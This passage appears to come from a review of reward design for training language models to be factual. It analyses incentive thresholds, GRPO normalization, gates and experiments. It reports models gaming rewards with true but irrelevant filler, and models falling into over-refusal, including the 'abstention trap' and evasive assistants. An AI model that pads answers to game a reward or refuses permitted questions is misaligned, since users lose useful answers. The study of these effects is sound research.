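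A small deduction for thin answers can offset some of the caution. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 1 if evidence supports every claim, then subtract for low information density: 0.2 for a bare but sufficient answer, 0.1 for one with some extra detail, and nothing for a rich one. At $p = 0.05$, a bare answer with one claim has an expected reward of 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75. A rich answer with five claims gets 0.77, but one with six gets only 0.74. So the rich answer does better than the bare one only if the judge considers five claims enough to be rich.

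### How much credit makes a claim worth writing

Now add a credit of $v$ points for each claim that is correct and useful. A useful claim has an expected value of $v(1-p) - wp$, which is positive when

$$p < \frac{v}{v+w}$$

If a correct claim adds 1 point and a wrong claim subtracts 1, the model should write any claim that is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong claim subtracts 5 points instead, the model should write a claim only when its chance of error is below one sixth. If correct claims add nothing, the model should not write any claim that might be wrong.

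*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) credits the rule to Chow, who published it in 1970 for deciding when to reject a case instead of classifying it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives it for a model that can answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. This is the same threshold, expressed as confidence instead of risk.

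*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a mistake if the user wants the model to answer only when it is more than $t$ confident. A target of 90% requires a penalty of 9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) The paper notes that some exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have similarly penalized wrong answers.

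Only the ratio of credit to penalty affects the threshold. In an example from *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. That sets the same 85% confidence threshold as a credit of 1 and a penalty of 5.67. The paper adds that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows how likely it is to be right.

A reward that seems to encourage caution can still favor guessing when the model is very unsure. For short questions, Wang and colleagues give 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. Compared with refusing, a correct answer gains 0.9 and a wrong one loses 0.1. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the chance of being correct is above 10%.

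Giving every claim the same credit also favours vague claims over precise ones. Suppose a model can state a precise fact with a 5% risk of error or a vague version with no risk, and a correct claim earns 1 point. If an error loses 5 points, the vague version scores 1 point and the precise one averages 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. The precise fact is the better choice only if it earns more than about 1.32 points when correct. A scheme meant to encourage specific writing therefore has to give extra credit for details, as a weighted rubric can.

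### Whether to mention the wind speed

Suppose the model answering the bridge question has a figure for the wind speed, with a 25% chance that it is wrong. It could also leave the figure out. The better choice depends on the scheme:

| Scheme | Credit if right | Penalty if wrong | Include if risk is below | Best choice at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's MQM weights | 0 | 5 | 0% | leave out |
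| The same, with a small credit | 1 | 5 | 17% | leave out |
| Bridge rubric | 3 | 6 | 33% | include |
| Equal credit and penalty | 1 | 1 | 50% | include |

The model knows the same thing in every row, but the reward determines whether the reader learns it.

The rubric's incentives vary by fact. Explaining how the twisting grew earns 8 points, and no criterion penalizes a false explanation. The threshold for the chance of error is therefore 8/(8+0), or 100%, so an attempt raises the expected score even when the model will probably get it wrong.

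Answer A is close to the best a model can do under pure deductions, because its five sentences carry almost no risk of a deduction and only an empty answer would carry less.

### Credit hidden in an error-based reward

It would be easy to conclude that negative rewards shorten answers and positive ones lengthen them, but the signs alone don't settle this. Wu and colleagues trained one reward model to detect false or unverifiable sentences and another to detect irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent parts of sentences. Each pays +1 for a segment it considers clean and −1 for a faulty one. The expected total for $n$ segments is

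$$n(1-p) - np = n(1-2p)$$

which grows with length whenever $p$ is below one half. With $k$ faulty segments, the total is $n - 2k$. In other words, the reward deducts 2 points per faulty segment and also pays 1 point for every segment, good or bad.

For factual errors in the bridge answers, this formula gives Answer A +5 for five clean sentences. Answer B gets +3 for five clean sentences and two faulty ones. The corrected B gets +7 and finally beats A, but only because it has more sentences. Eight sentences as vague as A's would score +8. The reward model for relevance can limit such padding, since it treats repetition as a fault.

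Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, tried several ways of turning error labels into a reward for each word. These are three of them:

| Word | MQM weights | The team's own weights | Reversed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | +8 | −1 |
| In a minor error | −1 | +4 | −2 |
| In a major error | −5 | +2 | −4 |
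| In a critical error | −25 | +1 | −8 |

The team's own weights add a point for a word even if it belongs to a critical error, while the reversed weights subtract a point for a correct word. In open-ended writing, the first set should encourage a model to write endlessly and the second to write nothing. In translation, models trained with the two sets scored only 1.3 points apart on COMET, an automatic quality metric, probably because the source text largely determines how long a translation should be.

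A fraction can also contain a hidden credit. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) gives the ordinary formula for factual precision, which pays 1 for a single supported claim and also for fifty. Chen and colleagues, who proposed counting supported claims as the detail level, use a smoothed version with $F$ supported claims out of $T$:

$$\frac{F}{T+1}$$

The 1 in the denominator was added to prevent division by zero, but it also rewards detail. An answer with one supported claim scores 0.50, an answer with fifty scores 0.98, and an empty answer scores 0.

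Adding a claim raises this fraction if its chance of being correct is higher than the current score. After one correct claim, the next needs to be more than 50% certain. After nine correct claims, it needs to be more than 90% certain, and after 49, more than 98%. The formula therefore encourages a model to make some claims, but to be more cautious as its score rises.

The full reward adds two terms:

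$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,[\text{better than a reference answer}]$$

The bracket equals 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The logarithm rewards detail at a declining rate. In a long answer with few errors, another correct claim adds about $\lambda/T$ to the score, while a wrong one subtracts about $1/T$. Both amounts shrink at the same rate as the answer grows, so the acceptable risk of error settles near $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ instead of falling to zero. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the answer already has fifty correct claims, the next claim is worth adding if its chance of being wrong is below about 11%. Without the logarithm, the limit would be 2%.

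The logarithm rewards any supported claim, whether or not it answers the question. The third term is meant to prevent irrelevant answers, but it adds a fixed amount only once. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) finds that this term contributes little, so true filler gets the same reward as a relevant fact. Filler should have $v = 0$ in the threshold, but this reward gives it the same $v$ as everything else.

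### What group-relative training leaves out

If a scorer adds $c$ points to every answer to the same prompt, the group's average also rises by $c$, so the differences that group-relative training uses stay the same. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) includes this cancellation in its proof. Scores of 100 and 94 for Answers A and B have the same effect as scores of 0 and −6. Adding enough points to make every score positive therefore doesn't stop a deduction-only reward from favoring writing nothing. Adding a point per sentence does change the incentive, because answers differ in how many sentences they have.

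The original GRPO algorithm then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can erase the size of a penalty. He and colleagues work through the case in which a group contains only two different rewards. If a fraction $\rho$ of the answers gets the higher one, the results after division are

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}} \quad\text{and}\quad -\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

In a group of wrong answers and abstentions, a penalty of 9 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. The threshold $v/(v+w)$ depends on the size of the penalty, so a model can't learn it from these groups. Only a group with correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserves the size of the penalty, and such groups were rare in training.

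He and colleagues fix this by subtracting the average without dividing, as Chen and colleagues also do. Large penalties can then dominate training, so He and colleagues scale down the credit and penalty together when the confidence target is high, which keeps their ratio and the threshold the same. Division should be less of a problem for summed penalties on long texts, because eight long answers will usually have more than two different totals.

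### Ties and small side rewards

If all the sampled answers to a prompt are free of errors, a deduction-only reward gives them the same score. Each score then equals the group's average, so the model learns nothing from these answers. Answer A and the corrected Answer B tied for the same reason.

Bay and Yearick give the probability of such a tie when an answer can only pass or fail. If each of $G$ answers passes with probability $q$, all of them get the same reward with probability

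$$q^G + (1-q)^G$$

The chance that all eight answers in a group get the same score is under 1% when the pass rate is 50%, 43% when it is 90% and 92% when it is 99%. An all-or-nothing reward therefore gives a model less to learn from as it makes fewer errors. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would tie on a large collection of mathematics problems.

Answers can also tie on credits. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the sampled answers on one rubric criterion at a time, and a criterion has no effect if every answer gets the same score on it. If none of the answers explains why the bridge's designers missed the danger, it doesn't matter how many points that explanation is worth. Training can make a rare insight more common, but only if at least one sampled answer contains it.

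When answers tie on the main reward, any smaller term decides the outcome. Suppose eight answers are all error-free, and a length penalty takes 0.01 points from the four longest. The short answers then score 1 and the long ones 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.005. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the short answers get +1 and the long ones −1. They would get the same values if the short answers were all correct and the long ones all contained errors.

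*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves a similar result for models that recommend products. When 40 people name suitable items, an item named by only one person can receive the same boost as an item named by all 40. The paper calls this a worst case, and the effect disappears if the algorithm doesn't divide by each group's standard deviation.

A length penalty would therefore favour Answer A over the corrected B, while a small reward for general quality could favour B. Li, Wang and colleagues include both, with a weight of 0.1 on general quality. When all the factual rewards in a group tie, the balance between these two minor terms determines whether the model learns to write more or less.

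The training algorithm can also bias the length of answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, explains that the original GRPO averages its updates over the words, or parts of words, in each answer. Each word in a long wrong answer is therefore penalised less than each word in a short one. This favours longer wrong answers, even if the reward favours brevity.

### What keeps a model from falling silent

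If silence scores so well, models trained on error penalties should soon stop answering. One thing that restrains them is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training then maximizes

$$\text{reward} - \beta \times \text{drift}$$

where drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of different answers have changed, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

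In theory, the best solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Two answers with the same reward therefore keep their original odds against each other. With all-or-nothing scoring and a small $\beta$, the model almost stops giving answers that contain errors and gives the rest in their original proportions, so training doesn't favor saying nothing over giving a detailed answer that is entirely correct.

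Short answers still become more common, because a larger share of them has no errors. Suppose the starting model writes five claims 10% of the time and twenty claims 90% of the time, and each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong. After training removes the answers with errors, the share of five-claim answers rises to 19%, and the other 81% still make twenty claims.

This solution assumes that the model can learn which of its answers contain errors. If it can't, writing less is the only way to make fewer mistakes, and the drift penalty must exceed the reward it gains by doing so. A model that originally refused one prompt in a thousand would incur a penalty of $\beta \ln 1000$ for refusing every prompt, or about 0.007 when $\beta$ is 0.001 and 0.021 when $\beta$ is 0.003. If its usual answer has twenty claims with a 5% risk of error each, refusing would raise its expected all-or-nothing reward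 by 0.64. Penalties this small couldn't stop the model from refusing every prompt if training continued until it reached the best possible reward.

In practice, training stops much earlier. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that raising $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.003 prevented overly short answers. They also stop training if the model's score on any test of general ability falls by more than 10%. The drift penalty probably works mainly by making the model change more slowly and steering it towards error-free answers it already tends to write.

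A separate reward for quality or completeness more directly discourages a model from writing little or nothing. In Chen and colleagues' formula, an empty answer should lose the comparison with the reference. Wu and colleagues add a reward model trained to identify which of two answers leaves out less information. Wang and colleagues removed the drift penalty, so their formula relies more on its deduction for low density.

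### Gates and vetoes

When a score adds up credits and penalties, a good explanation can offset a dangerous mistake. A gate prevents this by withholding credit after a serious failure. Two recent systems for training models to answer questions about images use gates, and both bring back some of the caution that all-or-nothing scoring encourages.

The V-Rubrics system of Tian and colleagues combines a reward for the final answer with partial credit from a rubric. With the gate written out as $g$, the reward is

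$$R = g\left[\alpha R_{\text{answer}} + (1-\alpha)\sum_j \rho_j s_j\right]$$

Here $s_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\rho_j$ is that criterion's share of the positive weights, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The rubric also lists "pitfalls", which are likely mistakes such as describing an object that isn't in the image. The pitfalls have nominal weights of −1 or −2, but if the judge confirms one, $g$ becomes 0 and the response loses all the credit it earned for its answer and its rubric criteria.

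Suppose a response has already earned $S$ points. Another claim would add $v$ points if correct but trigger the veto if wrong. Writing it pays when $(1-p)(S+v) > S$, or

$$p < \frac{v}{S+v}$$

This is the earlier threshold with $w$ replaced by $S$. The better the response already is, the more it has to lose.

In the bridge rubric, Answer B had earned 17 points before the judge considered the wind speed. The correct speed would add 3. With the ordinary deduction of 6 points for an error, including a figure raises the expected score if the chance that it is wrong is below 33%. With a veto, which sets the whole score to 0, that chance must be below 3/20, or 15%. B's wind speed was false, so replacing the deduction with a veto lowers its score from 44% to 0, the same as Answer A's.

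If every false claim triggered the veto and every correct one earned $v$, an answer with $n$ claims, each with probability $p$ of being false, would have an expected reward of $nv(1-p)^n$. This is highest when $n$ is roughly $1/p$. At a 5% risk and 1 point per claim, the expected reward peaks at 7.2 with about twenty claims and is about 3.9 with either five or fifty. A veto combined with credits therefore discourages long answers but still makes answering better than writing nothing. In V-Rubrics, only the listed pitfalls trigger the veto, so it encourages caution only about mistakes that the rubric's author anticipated.

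Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, divide their criteria into essential and additional ones. The final reward is

$$\tilde r = m_{\text{content}} \times m_{\text{format}} \times \sum_k w_k \tilde s_k$$

where $\tilde s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$, adjusted within the group, and $w_k$ is its weight. The content gate, $m_{\text{content}}$, is 0 if any essential score is below 0.5, or if two or more are at least 0.5 but below 1. Otherwise it is 1. The format gate closes for faults such as repetition loops and mixed languages. Responses over the length limit also score 0.

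Unlike a veto on mistakes, this gate gives an empty response nothing, because many essential criteria require something to be present, such as the correct reading from a chart. That may be one reason Yu's team could do without a drift penalty. But a response must pass every essential criterion. If it has an independent 95% chance of fully meeting each of five criteria, and anything less counts as failure, it passes the gate only 77% of the time. When an essential criterion forbids a mistake, any optional detail that could contain that mistake also puts the whole score at risk.

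The adjustment within groups can make the gate stricter than it looks, because it enlarges small differences between responses' scores on each criterion. When the best response is above the pass threshold, only responses that match it get an adjusted score of 1. Under the published formulas, a response that falls slightly short of the group's best on two essential criteria therefore loses all its credit, even if it originally scored 0.95 on both.

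Gates also create ties among failures. If each response to a difficult question has a 10% chance of passing, all eight responses in a group will fail 43% of the time. They then all score 0, even if some came much closer to passing than others, so the model learns nothing from the difference.

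## Training experiments with rewards built from errors

In several experiments, models trained on error-based rewards wrote shorter answers with fewer facts. In others, they wrote longer answers that strayed from the question, and in still others they dropped false claims and kept nearly all the true ones. Most of the experiments used small open models, so larger models may behave differently.

### Removing one penalty at a time

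Wu and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments in 2023 on T5-large, which is tiny by today's standards. The model was given relevant passages and answered ambiguous factual questions. The team trained it with all three reward models, for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, then repeated the training, leaving out one reward model at a time. The percentages are the share of the text with no detected error.

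| Rewards used | Average length | No relevance error | No factual error | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 96.69 | 51% | 74% | 0.07 |
| All three | 101.76 | 52% | 83% | 0.27 |
| Without completeness | 93.92 | 57% | 80% | 0.12 |
| Without relevance | 179.31 | 25% | 77% | 0.74 |
| Without factuality | 78.08 | 72% | 64% | −0.18 |

When the two error detectors were the only rewards, training shortened answers by 3% and still raised their completeness score slightly. Removing the completeness reward probably had such a mild effect because both detectors give +1 for every clean segment, which rewards length.

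Without a penalty for false sentences, the model tended to answer directly, ignore the passages and make things up. Adding the penalty made its answers longer because it relied more on the passages, which were the safest text available. With no penalty for irrelevance, it copied so much from them that the average length reached 179.

A heavier penalty for irrelevance shortened the answers but made them less accurate. As Wu and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 0.2 to 0.3 and then 0.4, the average length fell from 109.63 to 98.66 and then 74.92. The share of sentences with no detected factual error fell from 86% to 82% and then 76%. More than 80% of the factual errors that people had marked were in the direct answer to the question, so cutting the background left the part with the most errors.

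These scores come from the same reward models that guided the training, and those models were often wrong. The relevance detector was right 70% of the time and the factual one 78%. People judged the model trained with all three rewards, and found its answers more complete than the starting model's in 23% of pairs and less complete in 11.5%. They didn't judge the versions trained with a reward left out.

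### When every claim needs support

Wang and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, with an all-or-nothing reward that requires support for every claim, minus a small deduction for thin answers. In one version, the judge checked only the final answer. In another, the model also summarized its reasoning and the judge checked the summary.

They tested the models on 100 biography requests from FActScore, 100 LongFact questions that call for several paragraphs, and Facts Grounding questions about a supplied document. The table gives the average number of correct claims per answer, out of all claims. The number of correct claims is calculated by multiplying the published number of claims by the published share that were correct.

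| Model and test | Before training | Only the answer judged | Summarized reasoning judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 4.8 of 16.6 | 2.7 of 5.2 | 6.1 of 8.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 20.3 of 22.6 | 10.8 of 11.2 | 14.3 of 14.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, documents | 7.1 of 8.5 | 4.2 of 4.5 | 3.9 of 4.2 |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 3.8 of 19.7 | 3.1 of 9.6 | 3.1 of 11.3 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 19.7 of 23.3 | 14.4 of 15.9 | 14.5 of 15.9 |
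| MiMo-7B, documents | 12.1 of 14.2 | 5.9 of 6.2 | 5.1 of 5.4 |

Every total fell, even though the reward already penalized answers with little content. The tradeoff was worst where the model had been mostly right. On LongFact, when only the answer was judged, Qwen3-4B lost more than nine correct claims per answer and fewer than two false ones.

Most of the claims in the biographies had been false, so cutting claims did less harm. When the judge checked the summarized reasoning, Qwen3-4B's correct claims rose from 4.8 to 6.1. That result is based on 100 questions, and MiMo-7B's correct claims fell slightly under the same training.

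Refusals explain part of the drop. The trained Qwen3-4B models refused about 30% of the biography requests, and the scoring counted a refusal as a fully correct answer. If the refused requests were otherwise typical, refusals alone would have lowered the average from 16.6 claims to about 11.6. When only the answer was judged, the average fell to 5.2, so the remaining answers must have become much shorter too.

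The reward for long answers may not have caused all of this. The same training included short questions, on which a refusal earned more than a wrong answer, and mathematics problems, a quarter of which had no answer. Wang and colleagues think the caution spread from these tasks to the biographies.

Another of their results makes that less certain. They trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to admit ignorance. When tested without the instruction, it failed on every unanswerable question. Unless the biography prompts included such an instruction, the reward for long answers may have taught some of the refusals directly. The training also had no drift penalty to slow the change.

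### Attempts to restore the length

Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to make the answers more informative. In the first, a judge compared each answer with one from the original model, and the new answer earned a point if the judge found it more informative. The judge was supposed to ignore accuracy. The number of claims hardly rose, possibly because the original answers contained so many false statements that the judge preferred the shorter ones anyway.

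The second method gave credit, up to 1, for the number of claims in an answer relative to the number in the original model's answer. Answers became longer late in training, but accuracy was the lowest of all the methods on all three tests. The low accuracy isn't surprising, because the credit counted false claims as well as true ones.

Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, found the same problem in a model that answers questions about images. The model's accuracy reward rose during training while its responses got shorter, and many were incomplete. They added a penalty for any wrong response shorter than the shortest correct one in its group, and response length stabilized. This avoids rewarding padding in correct answers. It would not affect Answer A, though, because an answer with no errors never incurs the penalty.

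### Changing only the reward

In a later study from the same group, *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 4,000 prompts, half with a document to work from and half without. They left out the short questions on which the earlier training had rewarded refusals. Only the reward changed between versions, so its effect is easier to see than in the earlier study.

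In one version, an answer received a reward of 1 if every sentence had support and 0 otherwise. Qwen3-4B's share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41%, while its average number of claims fell from 16.0 to 11.7. The average for a second model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, fell from 19.4 to about 9. The strict reward can therefore shorten answers without separate training in refusal.

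The loss of useful content is less clear for Qwen3-4B. Its score for covering the information a question required fell from 0.46 to 0.33, but about 70% of that drop came from one of the four tests, writing biographies from memory. Coverage on that test collapsed under every reward, even one that credited coverage. On the other three tests together, the score fell only from 0.48 to 0.43. The Llama-based model's coverage fell on all four tests.

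In early runs, the Llama-based model's answers shrank sharply within a few training steps, so the researchers trained both models with a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. The penalty deters one-line replies, but an answer can be long enough to avoid it and still have little substance.

They also tried adding Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' credits for detail and relevance, each with a weight of 0.1. The number of claims Qwen3-4B made rose to 19.9, more than before training, but the Llama-based model still made only about 9. The detail credit is small compared with the reward for a fully supported answer. Doubling the number of supported sentences adds about 0.07, so it raises the expected reward only if the chance of a fully supported answer falls by less than 7 percentage points.

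The strict reward also made the model worse at writing that has few facts to check. On creative-writing prompts, Qwen3-4B won 20.8% of comparisons with a fixed opponent before training and 10.8% afterwards.

### Dropping the false claims and keeping the true ones

Chen, Asai and colleagues also used an all-or-nothing reward, Binary RAR, but got a much better result. The number of claims per biography written by Qwen3-8B fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims it dropped were false.

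Its answers to everyday requests also became shorter but were preferred about as often. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers with those of a fixed opponent, its length-adjusted win rate went from 54.7% to 53.9%.

One likely reason is that Binary RAR penalizes only claims that the retrieved documents contradict. Under Wang and colleagues' method, an answer loses the entire reward if it includes a true claim that the documents don't mention. Training this way encourages a model to leave out obscure facts, even when it is confident in them.

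The drift penalty may also have helped, although the evidence is mixed. A penalty of 0.003 prevented overly short answers, but the Qwen3-8B model that kept its correct claims trained with a weaker penalty of 0.001. Qwen3-4B used 0.003, so 0.001 may have been too weak only for the smaller model.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The team stopped training early, which would have avoided some of the damage that longer training might do. They also reported the number of correct claims only for biographies, where over two thirds of the original claims were false. Wang and colleagues' models lost more correct claims on the tests where most of their claims had been true, so Binary RAR might do worse on questions like those.

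### True facts that don't answer the question

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewarded factual precision and found that the effect depended on how they used the reward. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions, then fine-tuned it on the most precise answer to each. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the average number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

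Choosing examples this way favors short answers even if the model makes errors at the same rate at every length, because a short answer is more likely to contain no errors.

The team then continued with group-relative training, in which the model could generate new kinds of answers and was trained on the rewards they received. With precision as the only reward, the number of supported claims rose to 30.0, well above the original number. But the answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's, because some of the added facts had little to do with the question.

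The table shows the effect of adding credits for detail and relevance. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, and the figures are averages over six tests.

| Reward | Weight on detail | Weight on relevance | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
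| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding detail but not relevance gave the best precision and the worst win rate. The trained model scored higher than the original on accuracy and informativeness, but the judge preferred the original almost two-thirds of the time. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that the new answers contained more general statements, which were correct but less relevant.

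In an early run, for example, the model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. A model could similarly answer the Tacoma Narrows question by describing how suspension bridges work in general.

The smoothed formula gives a slightly higher reward for more claims, but that can't account for much of the increase. At a precision of 70%, going from 30 claims to 40 adds only about 0.005 to the reward. It is more likely that safe, general facts act as filler and raise precision.

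The detail credit also has a surprisingly large effect. At a weight of 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds about 0.002 to the reward, far less than the accompanying gain in precision, so some of the difference between those two rows may be chance variation between training runs. The relevance credit is more plausibly large enough to affect training, since winning a comparison adds 0.1.

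*Only Say What You Know* describes the detail and relevance terms as protection against very short responses. In this experiment, a model rewarded for precision alone already made more supported claims than the original model. Adding relevance to the reward lowered that number slightly, but the judge liked the answers better. No people checked the results, so both the claim counts and the preferences depend on automatic judges.

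### More claims without better answers

Li and colleagues saw a similar split between facts and preference when they trained Qwen2.5-14B. In one version, the only factual reward was the average truthfulness of the claims. They measured recall as the number of supported claims relative to a fixed target for each test.

| Test | Precision | Recall | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
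| LongWiki | 44% → 72% | 0.66 → 0.37 | not reported |
| LongFact | 69% → 79% | 0.61 → 0.63 | 36.8% |
| Factory | about 30% → 49% | 0.24 → 0.24 | 15.3% |

Li and colleagues describe this as a severe loss of recall, but recall fell only on LongWiki. On the other two tests, the answers contained about as many supported claims as before and the judge still preferred the original model's answers, so counting supported claims would not have detected whatever had become worse.

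The reward also included a small credit for general quality and a penalty for excessive length, so truthfulness wasn't the only influence. When the team moved half of the factual weight to a checklist of verified facts, recall on LongWiki rose to 0.68 and the win rates rose to 94.6% and 65.5%. Precision was lower than when truthfulness carried all of the factual weight, but still higher than before training on all three tests.

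### Why the results differ

These experiments changed several things at once, but their designs suggest that answers tend to get shorter when a single unsupported claim removes the whole reward. A strong penalty for drifting from the original model seems to limit this shortening, as does letting the model keep claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts.

If the reward is an average over claims and nothing checks whether the claims answer the question, a model can raise its reward by adding safe but irrelevant facts instead of cutting doubtful claims. Wu and colleagues' model took such facts from the supplied passages, while Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' model used general knowledge.

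Chen, Asai and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on the same models. Rewarding Qwen3-8B for the share of its claims that were correct lowered its AlpacaEval win rate from 54.7% to 42.2%, and its answers became more general and superficial. Binary RAR left the win rate nearly unchanged. The gap between the two rewards was much smaller on Qwen3-4B, whose win rate went from 41.7% before training to 38.4% with the correct-claims reward and 43.0% with binary RAR.

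They also trained a model on the share of claims that the documents didn't contradict, and it learned to write correct but less relevant statements. Penalizing only contradictions is therefore not enough to prevent filler if the reward is still an average.

Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison and found little difference between an all-or-nothing reward and one based on the share of supported claims, though the latter gave slightly better accuracy per claim. Both rewards kept the deduction for thin answers, which may have made them behave more alike.

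Neither problem was serious in two of the experiments. Binary RAR combined an all-or-nothing reward with a lenient definition of an error, a drift penalty and early stopping. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added a relevance credit to precision, and their model made 23% more supported claims than the original model and won 54.4% of comparisons. Their method isn't purely error-based, because the relevance credit rewards a strength.

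None of these experiments trained a model for open-ended writing on the full MQM formula, which sums penalties weighted by severity. An empty answer scores best under that formula because it incurs no penalties, but it is unknown how quickly a real model would move towards one.

### An attempt to reproduce the gains

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* retrained five methods, including Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward, and reproduced none of them in full. With that reward, precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. On general factual requests, precision rose from 61.9% to 64.7% and the number of supported claims fell from 20.0 to 18.1.

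The new run is weak evidence against the original result. It had a tenth as many training steps and trained only a small add-on to the model, called an adapter. The reward stayed flat during training, so the model had hardly begun to learn from it.

The same paper warns that the reward encourages filler, and answers with more true but irrelevant claims did score higher. But this run doesn't suggest that the retrained model had started to add filler. 36% of its biographies contained at least one such claim, which is at the low end of the 36% to 46% range among all the methods that produced long answers.

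Precision can be misleading. FAITH, a method that trains on short questions, reduced long answers to about one word. Its biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model, yet it had the highest precision of all the methods, at 37.4%, compared with 35.1% for the untrained model.

### When models learn to refuse

Another of the five methods, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer to a short question, 1 for admitting ignorance and −1 for a wrong answer, so a model should answer whenever it is more than two thirds sure. In the reproduction, the model still came to refuse almost everything when the researchers used the released learning rate or skipped a preliminary round of fine-tuning. With a different setup, its refusal rate was 0.2% by the end of training.

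*KARL* (2026) explains how this can happen. Early in training, many groups of sampled responses contain only wrong answers and refusals. A refusal always scores above the average in such a group, so training makes refusals more common. Soon the model rarely answers, so it has few chances to learn which questions it could have got right. *KARL* calls this an "abstention trap".

Training against harmful content had produced evasive answers well before these experiments. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant on crowdworkers' judgments of which replies were more helpful and which were more harmful. The assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and it could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after an objectionable request.

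Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues attributed this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. In *Constitutional AI*, they replaced the human judgments of harm with those of a language model, based on a list of written principles. They also trained the assistant to engage with a harmful request by explaining its objections. A bare refusal avoids harm just as well but gives the reader no reasons.

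## Training experiments with rewards built mostly from credits

Models trained with credit-based rewards tend to write much longer answers that cover more of the rubric, but they often add errors, padding and unrequested advice. Most of the evidence comes from small open models answering medical questions, with other language models as judges.

### Rubrics as training rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and science prompts, working from a reference answer. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, and each criterion got one of four labels that set its weight:

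| Label | Weight | Share of medical criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | 1.0 | 30.7% |
| Important | 0.7 | 34.1% |
| Optional | 0.3 | 22.1% |
| Pitfall | 0.9 | 13.1% |

The reward is the weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight. The team worded the pitfall criteria positively for training ("The response avoids misinformation"), so an answer earns credit for avoiding a likely mistake. In group-relative training, this works much like deducting points for making the mistake. Pitfall criteria carry about 16% of the weight in the medical rubrics.

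In another version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, and it scored 35.9% on 1,000 others. The model scored 23.9% when trained with a judge that had no rubric, and 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer but no rubric.

HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so this result mainly shows that the model learned to meet more criteria. Models trained on the science rubrics also improved on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, so they learned something that carries over to other tasks. But neither test would detect whether training had made answers bloated or off-topic.

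### Better with the rubric, worse without it

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for that kind of damage. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts, with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. When they classified the criteria for 500 of the prompts, presence criteria accounted for 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria for 8.6%.

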